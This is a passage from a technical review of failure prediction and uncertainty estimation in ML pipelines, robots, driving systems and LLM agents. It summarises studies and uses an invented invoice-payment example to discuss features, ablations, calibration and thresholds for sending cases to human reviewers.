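Choosing normal sequences at random probably made the task easier. The cars drove faster on average in normal sequences, and the vehicle-state predictor mostly erred on failures at high speed and successes at low speed, so it may have partly learned to tell busy junctions from open roads. A harder test would compare takeovers with uneventful drives through the same junctions. Kuhn describes an 80/10/10 split for training, validation and testing, with no separation by date or route, so results on unfamiliar roads could be worse.

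Some takeovers happened because the car's safety system detected that the car was too close to another vehicle or that its uncertainty about an object was too high. A predictor can anticipate these takeovers by learning the safety system's rules. That can give the driver more time, but it is less useful for predicting failures that the car would have missed. It would help to report results for these takeovers separately from the rest.

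This study predicts the failure of a whole system, but its features are only partly full-stack because they cover the inputs and outputs of the car's software and include no uncertainty measurements from the stages in between. Kuhn suggests adding the output of individual perception models, which the late-fusion design would make easy.

### Risk Advisor and the errors of one classifier

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* describes Risk Advisor, a system that predicts the errors of a single classifier. It needs only the classifier's training data and answers. For each training example, it records whether the classifier was wrong, then trains ten boosted-tree models to predict those errors from the same inputs.

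The ten models each return a probability of error, and Risk Advisor averages them to get P. It also calculates the entropy of P and divides it with the standard formula into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The overall score is

risk score = P − P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

The paper acknowledges that this score isn't a probability. It also doesn't always rise with P. The score is 1.5 when P is 50%, peaks at about 1.58 when P is 67%, and falls to 1.37 when P is 90%, so a case with a 90% chance of failing ranks below one with an even chance. Few classifiers are wrong that predictably, so the problem may rarely arise in practice. But in the invoice example, the 280 riskiest invoices would score 1.41 and rank below any group in which half the payments failed, so the company should rank its invoices by P instead.

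The paper compares the risk score with each classifier's own confidence and with Trust Score, a method based on distances to training examples. The risk score had a higher AUROC than both in 22 of 27 combinations of dataset and classifier, tied with the better of the two in three and fell below it in two. The improvement was small for neural networks that classify images (0.80 compared with 0.78 on CIFAR-10) but large for some random forests, which combine many decision trees. For one trained only on men to predict income, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

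The epistemic part was useful for choosing new training data. In one test, researchers trained a simple classifier to detect heart disease in American patients, then tested it on patients in Britain, Hungary and Switzerland. They added labelled cases from a reserve to the training data, starting with those that had the highest epistemic uncertainty. Adding 20% of the reserve raised accuracy on the new patients from about 60% to 90%. When they chose cases by the classifier's own confidence or by Trust Score, accuracy was still around 70% after adding 40% of the reserve.

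For the invoice company, Risk Advisor could predict when the field extractor will choose the wrong amount. To predict wrong payments, the company would have to change the target to whether the final payment was wrong and add features from the other stages. The company should also record errors on pages the extractor was not trained on, because an extractor that fits its training pages closely makes few errors there for Risk Advisor to learn from.

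### From perception errors to a robot's task

Research on robots has moved from predicting a component's errors towards predicting whether the robot will complete its task. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a model to predict a vision system's failures directly from sensor data, and tested it on small drones flying outdoors. They defined the vision system's failures "with respect to a task", so a mistake matters only if it affects the flight.

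*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich et al., 2022) used two predictors in sequence. Its wheeled robot estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras, which goes wrong on plain or shiny surfaces. The first predictor marks the parts of the image where the distance is probably wrong. A depth camera provides the correct distances during training, so nobody has to label images by hand.

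The second predictor estimates the chance that the robot will fail at its task. It distinguishes failures that end the task, such as a collision, from those that a person can correct, such as the robot stopping for an obstacle that isn't there. Its input is the marked parts of the picture, with everything else removed. One network processes these parts together and another processes each separately, and the system accepts a warning only if the output of both networks supports it. Training examples come from the moments before recorded failures.

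The robot keeps an estimate of the risk for each stretch of its route and updates it after every new picture:

new log-odds = log-odds from this picture + previous log-odds − starting log-odds

Suppose the starting risk is 1% and two consecutive pictures each indicate a 30% risk. The estimate rises to 30% after the first picture and 95% after the second, because both 30% figures are far above the starting risk and the formula treats them as independent evidence. If both pictures show the same shiny wall, they are closer to one piece of evidence, so 95% is too high. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it treated five readings of one blurred scan as five independent warnings.

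In tests, the robot used these estimates to choose safer routes. Rabiee and colleagues compared it with a robot that counts past failures in each place, and so must fail somewhere before it learns to avoid that place.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed with predictors | Completed by counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |

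The real-world tests are small, and the difference in the maze is only three tasks. The simulation provides better evidence, since the method avoided all but 3 of the 78 failures there, while counting past failures avoided all but 17. The predictor identified each type of failure only a little more than 70% of the time on single passes, but the robot could do better because it passed the same places repeatedly and combined what it saw.

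The design allows for several perception models, but the experiments used only one. It is still an important step towards full-stack estimation because it uses the error of one stage as a feature for predicting whether the task will fail. In the invoice system, one model would predict the reader's errors, and the predictor of wrong payments would use its output as a feature. The company could get plenty of training data for the first model by checking the text of a few thousand pages, even if few of the payments were wrong.

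### Learning only from successful runs

Even if a new system has no recorded failures, its builder can measure what the features look like when everything goes well and flag cases that look different.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested this idea on a simulated car. A single neural network steers the car from camera images, and a failure means leaving the road. The researchers measured the network's uncertainty in two ways, with ensembles and with dropout. They recorded the scores during normal laps in sunshine, fitted a curve to them and set the alarm threshold above nearly all of the scores.

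The alarms were then tested on 265 failures in simulations from earlier work. Some happened in severe weather or darkness, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and some in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks. The alarms were compared with two earlier methods, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle tries to reconstruct each camera picture and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the scene is unfamiliar. ThirdEye looks at which parts of the picture influence the steering.

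| Method | Failures caught, average | Correct alarms, average | Failures caught, 3 seconds ahead | Correct alarms, 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 84% | 89% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 84% | 71% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 83% | 34% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 64% | 53% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 82% | 24% |

The averages cover warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. The three-second figure is the most useful, because in earlier work with this simulator three seconds was enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour. The claim in the study's abstract that ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms" is true for the ensemble of 50 up to two seconds ahead, but not at three. In severe weather, more than half of the alarms from the ensemble of five were false.

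SelfOracle caught 95% of the failures in severe weather but only 57% of those caused by faulty networks. This makes sense, because in the second case the road looked normal and the fault was in the network. An invoice company that measures only how unusual each page looks would have the same problem after a bad update to its field extractor, so its failure predictor also needs some features from the extractor.

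Grewal and colleagues could fit the curve without failures, but they used recorded failures to choose how strict each alarm should be. They report each method's results at the strictness that worked best on those failures. A team with no recorded failures could not make that choice, so it should expect somewhat worse results. They tested only one driving network and leave systems with separate perception, prediction, planning and control for future work.

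Another weakness is that unusual cases are not always dangerous. Suppose the invoice company knows only about its correct payments. Among these, about 5.6% have a blurred scan without disagreement, 5.5% have disagreement without blur, and 0.4% have both. A method that flags rare combinations would correctly rank the group with both as the most suspicious. But it would treat the other two groups as about equally suspicious, because the company needs recorded failures to learn that payments with only blur fail 11.9% of the time and those with only disagreement 4.7%.

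The company could therefore start with a method that learns from successes, then switch to a trained predictor once it has a few hundred failures. The first method would still be useful as a second alarm, because the predictor may assign a low risk to a kind of invoice that was missing from its training data.

### Removing one group of features at a time

Features from every stage cost money to compute and store, so the company should check that they improve the predictions. In an ablation study, the builder removes one group of features, retrains the predictor and compares the results on the same test cases. Retraining matters because the remaining features may make up for some of the loss.

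In the invoice example, the test could count how many wrong payments clerks would find in 280 checks.

| Features used | Wrong payments found |
|---|---|
| Matcher's score, blur and disagreement | 247 |
| Matcher's score and blur | 101 |
| Matcher's score and disagreement | 92 |
| Matcher's score only | 14 |

Removing the matcher's score from the full set would change nothing, because it is the same for every invoice. Removing either of the others more than halves the number of wrong payments found. If two features measure nearly the same thing, removing one may appear harmless even though removing both would hurt the predictor. The builder should therefore remove related features together, for example all the measurements of scan quality.

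Kuhn trained predictors for each kind of driving data and tried every combination.

| Data used | Accuracy | AUROC | Time for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state and planned path | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| Vehicle state and images | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Planned path and images | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Images clearly justify the computation they require, because removing them reduces accuracy by eight percentage points. Removing the vehicle state reduces accuracy by only 0.3 points and leaves the AUROC unchanged. With about 525 test sequences, that difference is fewer than two sequences, so it could easily be chance. The vehicle-state predictor takes less than four milliseconds, though, so there is little reason to remove it.

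A feature that adds little in one setting may matter in another. Rabiee and colleagues compared their robot's failure predictor, which used perception-error features, with a network that learned to predict failures directly from whole camera images. The two did about equally well in the training environment, but the predictor with perception-error features was clearly better in a new one. The two also used different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. Still, a company that ran its removal test only on familiar suppliers might discard the features it will need most when a new supplier arrives. It should repeat the test on suppliers and time periods that the predictor has not seen.

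Finally, suppose the disagreement feature requires four extra extractors, each costing one cent per invoice, or 400 euros in total for 10,000 invoices. The feature finds 146 more wrong payments in the same 280 checks, so it pays for itself if each extra one found saves more than about 2.75 euros. Running the extra extractors only on the 880 blurred scans costs about 35 euros and finds the same 247 wrong payments, because the 280 riskiest invoices are all blurred.

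## Language-model pipelines and agents

Every invoice in the company's system passes through the same three stages, so every row of its training table has the same columns. Systems built on language models are less regular. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a typical pipeline, a retrieval stage searches documents for relevant passages, the model generates an answer from them, and a check accepts the answer or sends it back. The model may also make tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a database.

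In an agent, the model also chooses the next step based on the results so far. Suppose the company replaces its field extractor and order matcher with an agent. On a simple invoice, the agent looks up one order and proposes a payment in four steps. On a difficult one, it takes 40 steps, which include searching the order database three times, reading the supplier's contract and converting a currency. A column for "the score at step 17" would be empty for most runs, so the builder has to summarise each run, for example by its number of steps or its lowest score.

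Errors also spread differently in an agent than in a fixed pipeline, because before each step the model reads its context, which contains the task, its earlier steps and their results. If it writes the wrong order number, 4411, at step 3, every later step starts from that number. But an agent can also repair an error that a fixed pipeline would pass on. If a delivery note lists the order as 4417, the agent may go back and search again.

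### Reliability over 100 steps

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the run, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it would be 90%. The calculation shows how an agent that does well on short tasks can fail on most long ones, but real runs depart from it.

If the agent corrects half of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step and the success rate rises to 61%. Some errors are harmless, such as a search that finds nothing useful.

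Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose steps are 99.9% reliable on half of the tasks and 98.1% reliable on the other half. The average step reliability is still 99%, but 90% of the easy runs succeed and only 15% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 53%. As with the poor scans, the separate rates are more useful than the average.

The calculation can also be too optimistic. A company might measure 99% reliability per step by testing each step separately on short, correct inputs. If long contexts reduce that to 98%, only 13% of runs succeed. An error that stays in the context is harder to repair once later steps have built on it. A stuck agent also takes more steps, so the length of a run depends partly on how well the run is going.

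The bounds that gave 2% to 6% for the three invoice stages assume nothing about how errors coincide. Here they would put the failure rate anywhere from 1% to 100%, which is a strong reason to learn from recorded runs instead.

### Features from each part of a run

Some providers of language models return the probability of each token and others hide it. The company could collect the following features.

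| Part of the run | Feature | Available if token probabilities are hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Search scores, disagreement among sources | Yes, if the company runs the search |
| Generation | Token probabilities and their entropy | No |
| Generation | Disagreement between repeated answers | Yes, for the price of the extra answers |
| Tool calls | Error messages, timeouts, empty results | Yes |
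| Checks | Failed checks, number of retries | Yes |
| Whole run | Number of steps, repeated actions, length of text | Yes |
| Whole run | Stated confidence | Yes |

A low search score for the best passage suggests that the documents do not cover the question. But passages can score high and still disagree. If one version of a contract allows a 2% discount and another allows 3%, both will match the search well, so the builder should also record whether the sources give different figures.

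Token probabilities reflect wording as well as facts. A model may divide its probability between "EUR 1,250" and "1,250 euros", which mean the same thing. Generating the answer several times avoids this problem if a program compares the amounts instead of the words. Each run has to stop before the payment, or the company will pay the invoice more than once.

A tool timeout followed by a successful retry is probably harmless, so the builder should count unresolved errors separately. A tool can return a wrong result without an error message. Repeated actions are often informative, since an agent that runs the same search three times is probably stuck.

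Stated confidence is the model's answer to a question such as "How likely is this payment to be right, from 0 to 100?" It takes almost no extra computation, but without special training it is usually a poor predictor of failure.

A company that runs an open model on its own computers can record all of these features and the network's internal activations. With a closed model that hides token probabilities, it can still record most of the features in the table.

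### How a signal changes meaning

A later stage or a person may use a score for something that its designer never intended. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, survey research on what happens to uncertainty signals as they move through a system. They describe each use of a signal as

u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩

where s is the signal, o is what it is about, d is the decision it serves, r is the place where it becomes available, a is the person or component whose uncertainty it expresses, and c is the person or component that uses it. They distinguish three levels: within a single request to a model, between the components of a system, and outside the system among people and organisations.

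In one of their examples, an employee asks a company's policy assistant whether they can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy. The search finds spending limits for employees but little about contractors, and the system records that coverage is poor. The model then drafts an answer.

| Signal | What it is about | What it is for | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
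| Confidence inside the model | The draft answer | Controlling generation | The model |
| Score passed to the system | The draft answer | Deciding what to do next | The system |
| Warning that policy coverage looks incomplete | Whether there is enough information to decide | Informing a person | The member of staff or a reviewer |
| Record of many similar cases | Whether the assistant's safeguards are adequate | Governance | An auditor |

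When the system adopts the model's score, the score still refers to the draft, but the warning is about whether the policy contains the rule the staff member needs. A low score for the draft could not establish that. The warning is justified because the system also recorded the poor search results. If it had kept only the model's score, the model might have applied the employee limit to the contractor with high confidence, and nobody would have been warned.

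Xia and colleagues name three ways the meaning of an uncertainty signal can go wrong, and all three could happen with invoices. In semantic drift, a number comes to be treated as a different measure. For example, one program stores agreement among four of five extractors as 0.8, and another treats it as an 80% chance of being right. In object drift, the number comes to refer to something else, as when someone reads the matcher's high score for order 4411 as a score for the whole payment. In role mismatch, someone uses a signal for a decision it can't support. For example, a score that sorts the clerks' queue well may be unsuitable for approving payments automatically.

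Uncertainty signals can also lose detail between components. Xia and colleagues point out that a single number is easy to pass on but carries little information, while richer signals are harder to pass on. If the text reader reports 55% confidence in the last digit of 4417 but not that its second choice was a 1, the matcher can't check whether order 4411 also exists.

The survey is a useful list of things to check, though it doesn't measure how often any of them causes a failure. A failure predictor avoids some of the danger because it learns from outcomes how each feature relates to wrong payments, whatever the feature is called. But that relationship can change when someone changes the model.

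Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state the chance that its current attempt would succeed. Before this training, low token entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did in all three test environments. Afterwards, low entropy's AUROC for predicting success was below 0.5 in two of them (0.399 and 0.430), so it had become a weak sign of failure there. A company could face the same reversal without knowing it if its provider updates the model.

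### Hearing errors and comprehension errors

Many voice assistants are pipelines in which a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said and a language model responds to the transcript. A misheard word can therefore lead to an answer that suits the transcript but not what the user said. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find such errors before the model answered and ask the user about them.

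They distinguish between perception errors, which happen when noise or a bad connection damages the sound, and comprehension errors, which happen on clear recordings when the recogniser is unfamiliar with a word or an accent. This roughly matches the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Here too the remedies differ, since the system can ask the user to repeat the sentence somewhere quieter after a perception error, or ask for the spelling after a comprehension error.

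Peng and colleagues left the recogniser unchanged and trained small neural networks on its internal numbers. They collected comprehension errors by comparing its transcripts of clean recordings with the correct text, and perception errors by adding noise, echo and other distortions to recordings and marking the words that changed. A separate detector looks for missing words, which confidence scores can't reveal because the recogniser only scores words it outputs. Another detector is meant to identify the distortion.

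The baseline was a confidence score based on entropy, adjusted to give the same rate of false alarms as the detectors. On clean financial speech, the comprehension detector found 58% of the wrong words and the baseline found 24%. On accented English the figures were 39% and 13%, and for perception errors 52% and 42%. But on one unfamiliar collection, the baseline found 75% of the wrong words and the detectors found 44%.

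A language model then used the detectors' results to ask the user up to three rounds of questions. Peng and colleagues measured the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken). In their baseline, a language model corrected the transcript once, using the recogniser's alternative transcripts, without asking any questions.

| Speech | Original error rate | Correction without questions | Three rounds of questions |
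|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |
| English with an Indian accent | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| Financial speech with added noise | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |

The study's headline reduction of 31% is the best of these results and comes from the noisy financial speech. For newspaper text, asking questions was no better than correcting the transcript without asking any. This makes sense because a language model can often guess an ordinary word from the rest of the sentence, but can't recover a company name that noise has obscured.

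The reported 19% improvement in the final task is also the better of two results. Peng and colleagues distorted spoken requests from two collections and had a language model score the assistant's answers from 0 to 100. Clarification raised the average score from 69.1 to 82.5 (19%) on one collection and from 75.3 to 82.7 (10%) on the other. The scores with undistorted speech were 83.9 and 86.0, so clarification recovered most of the points lost to distortion.

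Both improvements depend on simulated users. A language model wrote the replies and a speech program read them in a clear voice. When the program imitated the original speakers' Indian accents, the error rate after three rounds rose from 4.72% to 5.15%, removing about a third of the gain. Less cooperative simulated users made no clear difference to the quality of the answers, but their replies went to the system as text. Real users may give up after being asked to spell two names.

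It is also unclear how much diagnosing the causes of errors contributes. On the noisy speech, sentences with a wrongly identified cause still improved about 60% as much as those with the right one. Sentences with errors that no detector found did not improve. Finding more errors would therefore probably help more than identifying their causes more accurately.

The detectors look for wrong words rather than wrong answers, so the system may ask about a word that doesn't affect the answer. A full-stack version would use the quality of the final answer to learn which words to ask about.

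### Checking a robot's steps

An earlier robotics paper, *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng et al., 2024), used a language model to divide an instruction into steps for a robot arm. After each step, a vision-language model judged from a photograph whether the step had worked. If its answer's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the robot asked a person instead.

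Zheng and colleagues compared three measures of uncertainty on 142 examples of successful and failed steps. When the model compared a photograph with a description of the expected result, it was right 57.5% of the time. Removing the answers that were most uncertain by token probability or entropy improved its accuracy. The model's stated confidence was much less useful, and it gave a usable figure in only 46% of these cases.

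This comparison was possible only with LLaVA, an open model, because the commercial GPT-4V did not provide token probabilities at the time. In the physical tests, a real robot arm asked for help when LLaVA's entropy was too high.

| Task | Success with GPT-4V, no help | Success with LLaVA, no help | Success with LLaVA and help | Checks passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sponge on a notebook | 10% | 30% | 70% | 28% |
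| Put a phone in a drawer | 20% | 50% | 80% | 32% |
| Open a drawer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 22% |

Having a person answer a quarter of the questions would improve almost any weak detector, but entropy also seemed to select the right questions to hand over. On the checks LLaVA answered itself, its accuracy rose from 58% to about 80% in the first two tasks and from 26% to 76% in the third, whereas asking for help at random should have left it roughly the same. The success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per task, so the exact gains are uncertain.

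### Predicting success from a whole run

Zheng and colleagues measured uncertainty one step at a time. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) instead combines measurements from an agent's entire run to predict whether its final answer is right. The predictor is a logistic regression on 48 features, nearly all based on token probabilities. The features describe how confidence changes between steps and varies within one, the start and end of the run, and the run's number of steps and length. One version keeps only the most useful features.

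They tested it on eight benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC of the smaller version on three of them.

| Benchmark | Agent's stated confidence | Token probability in the last step | Whole-run predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.644 |

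The improvement is consistent but moderate, and small on the hardest benchmark. The calibration gains look larger. On Humanity's Last Exam, the predictor reduced the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate from 66 percentage points to 3. But a well-calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which runs to check, like the order matcher's constant score of 0.95.

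In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which had only 100 to 400 runs, logistic regression had lower and more stable errors than neural networks that read the whole sequence of probabilities. A language model labelled the runs as right or wrong and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so some labels are wrong.

The most important feature usually came from the first or last step, which fits the idea that an uncertain conclusion is a sign of likely failure. But no group of features worked as well alone as in combination with others, and the best features varied by benchmark.

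Transfer to new tasks is therefore an important test. Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on one benchmark, applied it to a second without retraining, and compared it with a predictor trained on the second benchmark.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on new task | Calibration gap, transferred | Calibration gap, trained on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 0.732 | 0.729 | 7 points | 8 points |
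| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.629 | 0.706 | 30 points | 10 points |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645 | 0.644 | 50 points | 3 points |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA (tasks with planning and tools) | 0.647 | 0.686 | 12 points | 14 points |

Transfer worked well between two similar kinds of factual question and badly from factual questions to advanced science. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred predictor ranked the runs as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its stated probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. Similarly, if the invoice company applied its predictor to expense claims, it might still rank the claims correctly by risk, even if the true risk of a claim rated "10% risk" could be very different.

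On GAIA, a predictor trained on seven other benchmarks was slightly better calibrated than one trained on GAIA itself, but worse at ranking. Zhang and colleagues call this a promising step towards a universal predictor, but an AUROC of 0.647 is too low to support much confidence in one yet.

Predictors that use the model's internal activations get stronger results. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested the 48-feature predictor on three small open models that solved programming tasks in up to ten turns. The paper's own best method records the model's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, reduces the average to 64 numbers and applies logistic regression.

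Across the nine combinations of model and task, the average AUROC was 0.55 for the average token probability, 0.70 for the 48 features and 0.76 for the internal numbers. The internal method was best in eight of the nine. This is good evidence that a network's internal numbers contain information about success that token probabilities don't. However, the company could use the internal method only with an open model. Mammen and colleagues also trained and tested each predictor on the same model and kind of task, and the company would need to retrain the predictor whenever it changed models.

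### Run length and task difficulty

A predictor can also do well just by tracking how far along a run is. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a late step probably comes from a failed run.

Hathidara tested this possibility. His training method gives the agent a reward for each statement of confidence:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success. With training on recorded runs, the AUROC of the stated confidence rose substantially in all three environments, but a simple formula based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output was better in two of them.

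| Environment | Stated confidence before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training still added information beyond step number and length. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.626 to 0.811. The last column is encouraging for a company that can't obtain token probabilities, because step number and length are free to record. Anyone who proposes a more complicated predictor should first show that it beats these two features.

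He also separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognising a difficult task, and telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. His trained agent recognised from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but was much worse at telling attempts apart. In live tests, four versions of the training raised the AUROC of the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format.

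Recognising difficult tasks is enough to decide which invoices need a clerk. It may also save money, because the company can send those invoices to a clerk before the agent starts. It is not enough to choose between two payments that the agent proposes in separate runs on the same invoice.

### Asking a model to judge the finished run

All these features take work to collect, and a predictor needs labelled runs. The company could instead give another language model the invoice, the agent's log and the proposed payment, and ask whether the payment is right. Such a judge might catch errors that nobody designed a feature for. For example, it may well recognise that 1.25 euros is an implausible payment for 20 office chairs.

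There is little direct evidence about which approach is better. Zhang, Mammen and Hathidara all compared their methods with other measures taken from the agent, not with a separate model that judged the finished run. Their results show that an agent's untrained stated confidence predicts poorly, but they don't show that an independent judge would also predict poorly.

The evidence on judges is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, judges agreed closely with human experts, but on benchmark questions with known answers, and the invoice company has no correct answer to compare with when it pays. GPT-4V was right in only 34% to 38% of its checks on the robot arm. But that was in 2024 and it was judging photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge an invoice.

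A judge that sees only the agent's log can miss errors that features from the individual stages would help detect. Suppose the text reader misreads the last digit of an order number, and the log gives the number as 4411 and reports an exact match. The payment would look right to the judge, but the text reader's score for that digit would still indicate uncertainty. Giving the judge the original scan would also help, unless the judge misreads the same digit.

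Step-by-step features would have a clear advantage if they let the company stop a run early. Zhang and colleagues' predictor does not show this, because it uses features of the last step and so, like a judge, has to wait for the run to end. Waiting is fine for invoices if the agent can only propose a payment, but a warning at the end comes too late for an agent that deletes records or emails suppliers halfway through. For that kind of agent, the modest gains from the first few steps in Hathidara's live tests are more relevant.

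The company can combine the two approaches by using the judge's answer as another feature. It could compare how many wrong payments clerks find with the same 280 checks when they rank invoices by run length alone, the judge's answer alone, the step features alone, and all of these together. If the step features add nothing beyond the judge's answer and run length, the company can stop paying for them.

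## Choosing the threshold for calling a person

Ranking invoices by risk shows clerks which ones to check first, but the company also needs a threshold to decide where they should stop. It can set the threshold from the costs of mistakes and reviews, which requires well-calibrated risk estimates. Or it can fix the share of failures it is willing to miss, which requires only scores and a set of past failures.

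### Correcting the stated risks

A predictor trained on equal numbers of right and wrong payments can rank invoices well, but it overstates their risks. It would give the safest invoices, 1.8% of which fail, a risk of about 26%, so a 2% threshold would send all 10,000 invoices to the clerks.

The usual remedy is to learn a correction from past invoices that were not used in training. These invoices should be an ordinary sample, in which about 5% of payments are wrong.

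Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, fits a logistic regression to the predictor's output. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it to the log-odds:

corrected log-odds = A × stated log-odds + B

Fitting finds the A and B that make the recorded outcomes most likely. B moves every risk up or down, and an A below 1 makes extreme risks less extreme. For the predictor above, A would be about 1 and B about −ln 19, or −2.94, because ordinary invoices include 19 right payments for every wrong one. A predicted risk of 26% has log-odds of about −1.05, so the corrected log-odds are about −4 and the corrected risk is about 1.8%.

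Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the invoices by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group failed more often. Suppose three groups of 100 invoices, in order of rising score, contain 2, 9 and 5 wrong payments. The second group failed more often than the third, so the method merges them and estimates a risk of 14 in 200, or 7%, for both. The estimate for the first group stays at 2%.

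Isotonic regression can correct some errors that Platt scaling can't. The logistic regression without a combined term for blur and disagreement gave the four groups of invoices risks of 1.3%, 13%, 19% and 73%. Platt scaling would hardly change these risks, because training has already found the best weights and constant, and A and B only rescale them. With enough data, isotonic regression would replace the four risks with the true rates of 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9% and 88.1%.

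With too little data, isotonic regression fits chance variation. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared it with Platt scaling on boosted trees, using 32 to 8,192 cases, and Platt scaling did better below about 2,000. The invoice company should count failures as well as cases, since 2,000 invoices contain only about 100 wrong payments.

Isotonic regression can also return a risk of zero if none of the lowest-scoring invoices in the sample failed. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) points out that a large enough test will almost certainly include a positive case, here a failure, that scores below the whole sample. An invoice with a stated risk of zero would never go to a clerk, however much a mistake would cost, so the company should set a small minimum risk.

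Merging also creates ties. According to *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), Platt scaling preserves the ranking of cases, while isotonic regression can disrupt it. If the clerks have time for only half of a tied group, they should use the original scores to decide which half.

Two large comparisons differ on how much these corrections help. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments and scored each method by the share of its rivals it beat. For yes-or-no predictions by older models on tables of data, which is close to the invoice company's situation, the best corrections scored about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for uncorrected risks. For image classifiers, the best correction scored above 0.8, and uncorrected risks scored below 0.2. Platt scaling of the log-odds was among the three best methods on average, but applying it to the raw probabilities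 made the older models worse.

Platt scaling did less well in Manokhin and Grønhaug's *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026). Across 21 kinds of classifier, it improved the log-loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, only 49.8% of the time. Beta calibration, a more flexible relative, improved it 67.1% of the time. Strong models such as CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, seldom benefited from any correction. This may be partly because fitting the correction leaves less data for training the model, a problem that Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge.

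The company should therefore test the correction on more invoices before adopting it. A suitable measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated risk (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1). Calibration error alone is a poor guide. On one such measure, the best of Manokhin and Grønhaug's 21 models gave every case the same average risk.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong payment costs the company 200 euros, a review costs 4 euros, and reviewers catch every error, which real reviewers do not. Reviewing an invoice with risk p saves 200 × p euros on average, so it pays when

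p > 4 / 200 = 2%

In the invented example, three of the four groups are above 2%. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Invoices reviewed | Number of reviews | Wrong payments caught | Total cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 99,700 |
| Blurred with disagreement | 280 | 247 | 51,500 |
| All blurred scans | 880 | 318 | 39,600 |
| All with a risk above 2% | 1,430 | 344 | 36,500 |
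| Every invoice | 10,000 | 498 | 40,000 |

The rule leaves 154 wrong payments among the 8,570 invoices that nobody reviews. Reviewing one of these invoices would save 3.60 euros on average and cost 4 euros. If the cost of a review fell to 3.50 euros, reviewing every invoice would be cheapest. A small calibration error would also change the decision. If the predictor estimated this group's risk at 2.2% instead of 1.8%, the company would review everything and spend about 3,500 euros more than necessary.

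The threshold should also depend on how much a mistake on the invoice would cost. If it would cost 2,000 euros, a review is worth paying for when the risk of a mistake is above 0.2%. If it would cost 50 euros, the risk has to be above 8%.

So far the company could buy as many reviews as it wanted. If its clerks have time for only 600, they should check the 280 blurred invoices with disagreement and 320 of the 600 invoices that are blurred but show no disagreement. They would catch about 285 wrong payments, for a total cost of about 45,100 euros. The threshold in effect rises from 2% to 11.9%, and 280 invoices at that risk go unchecked.

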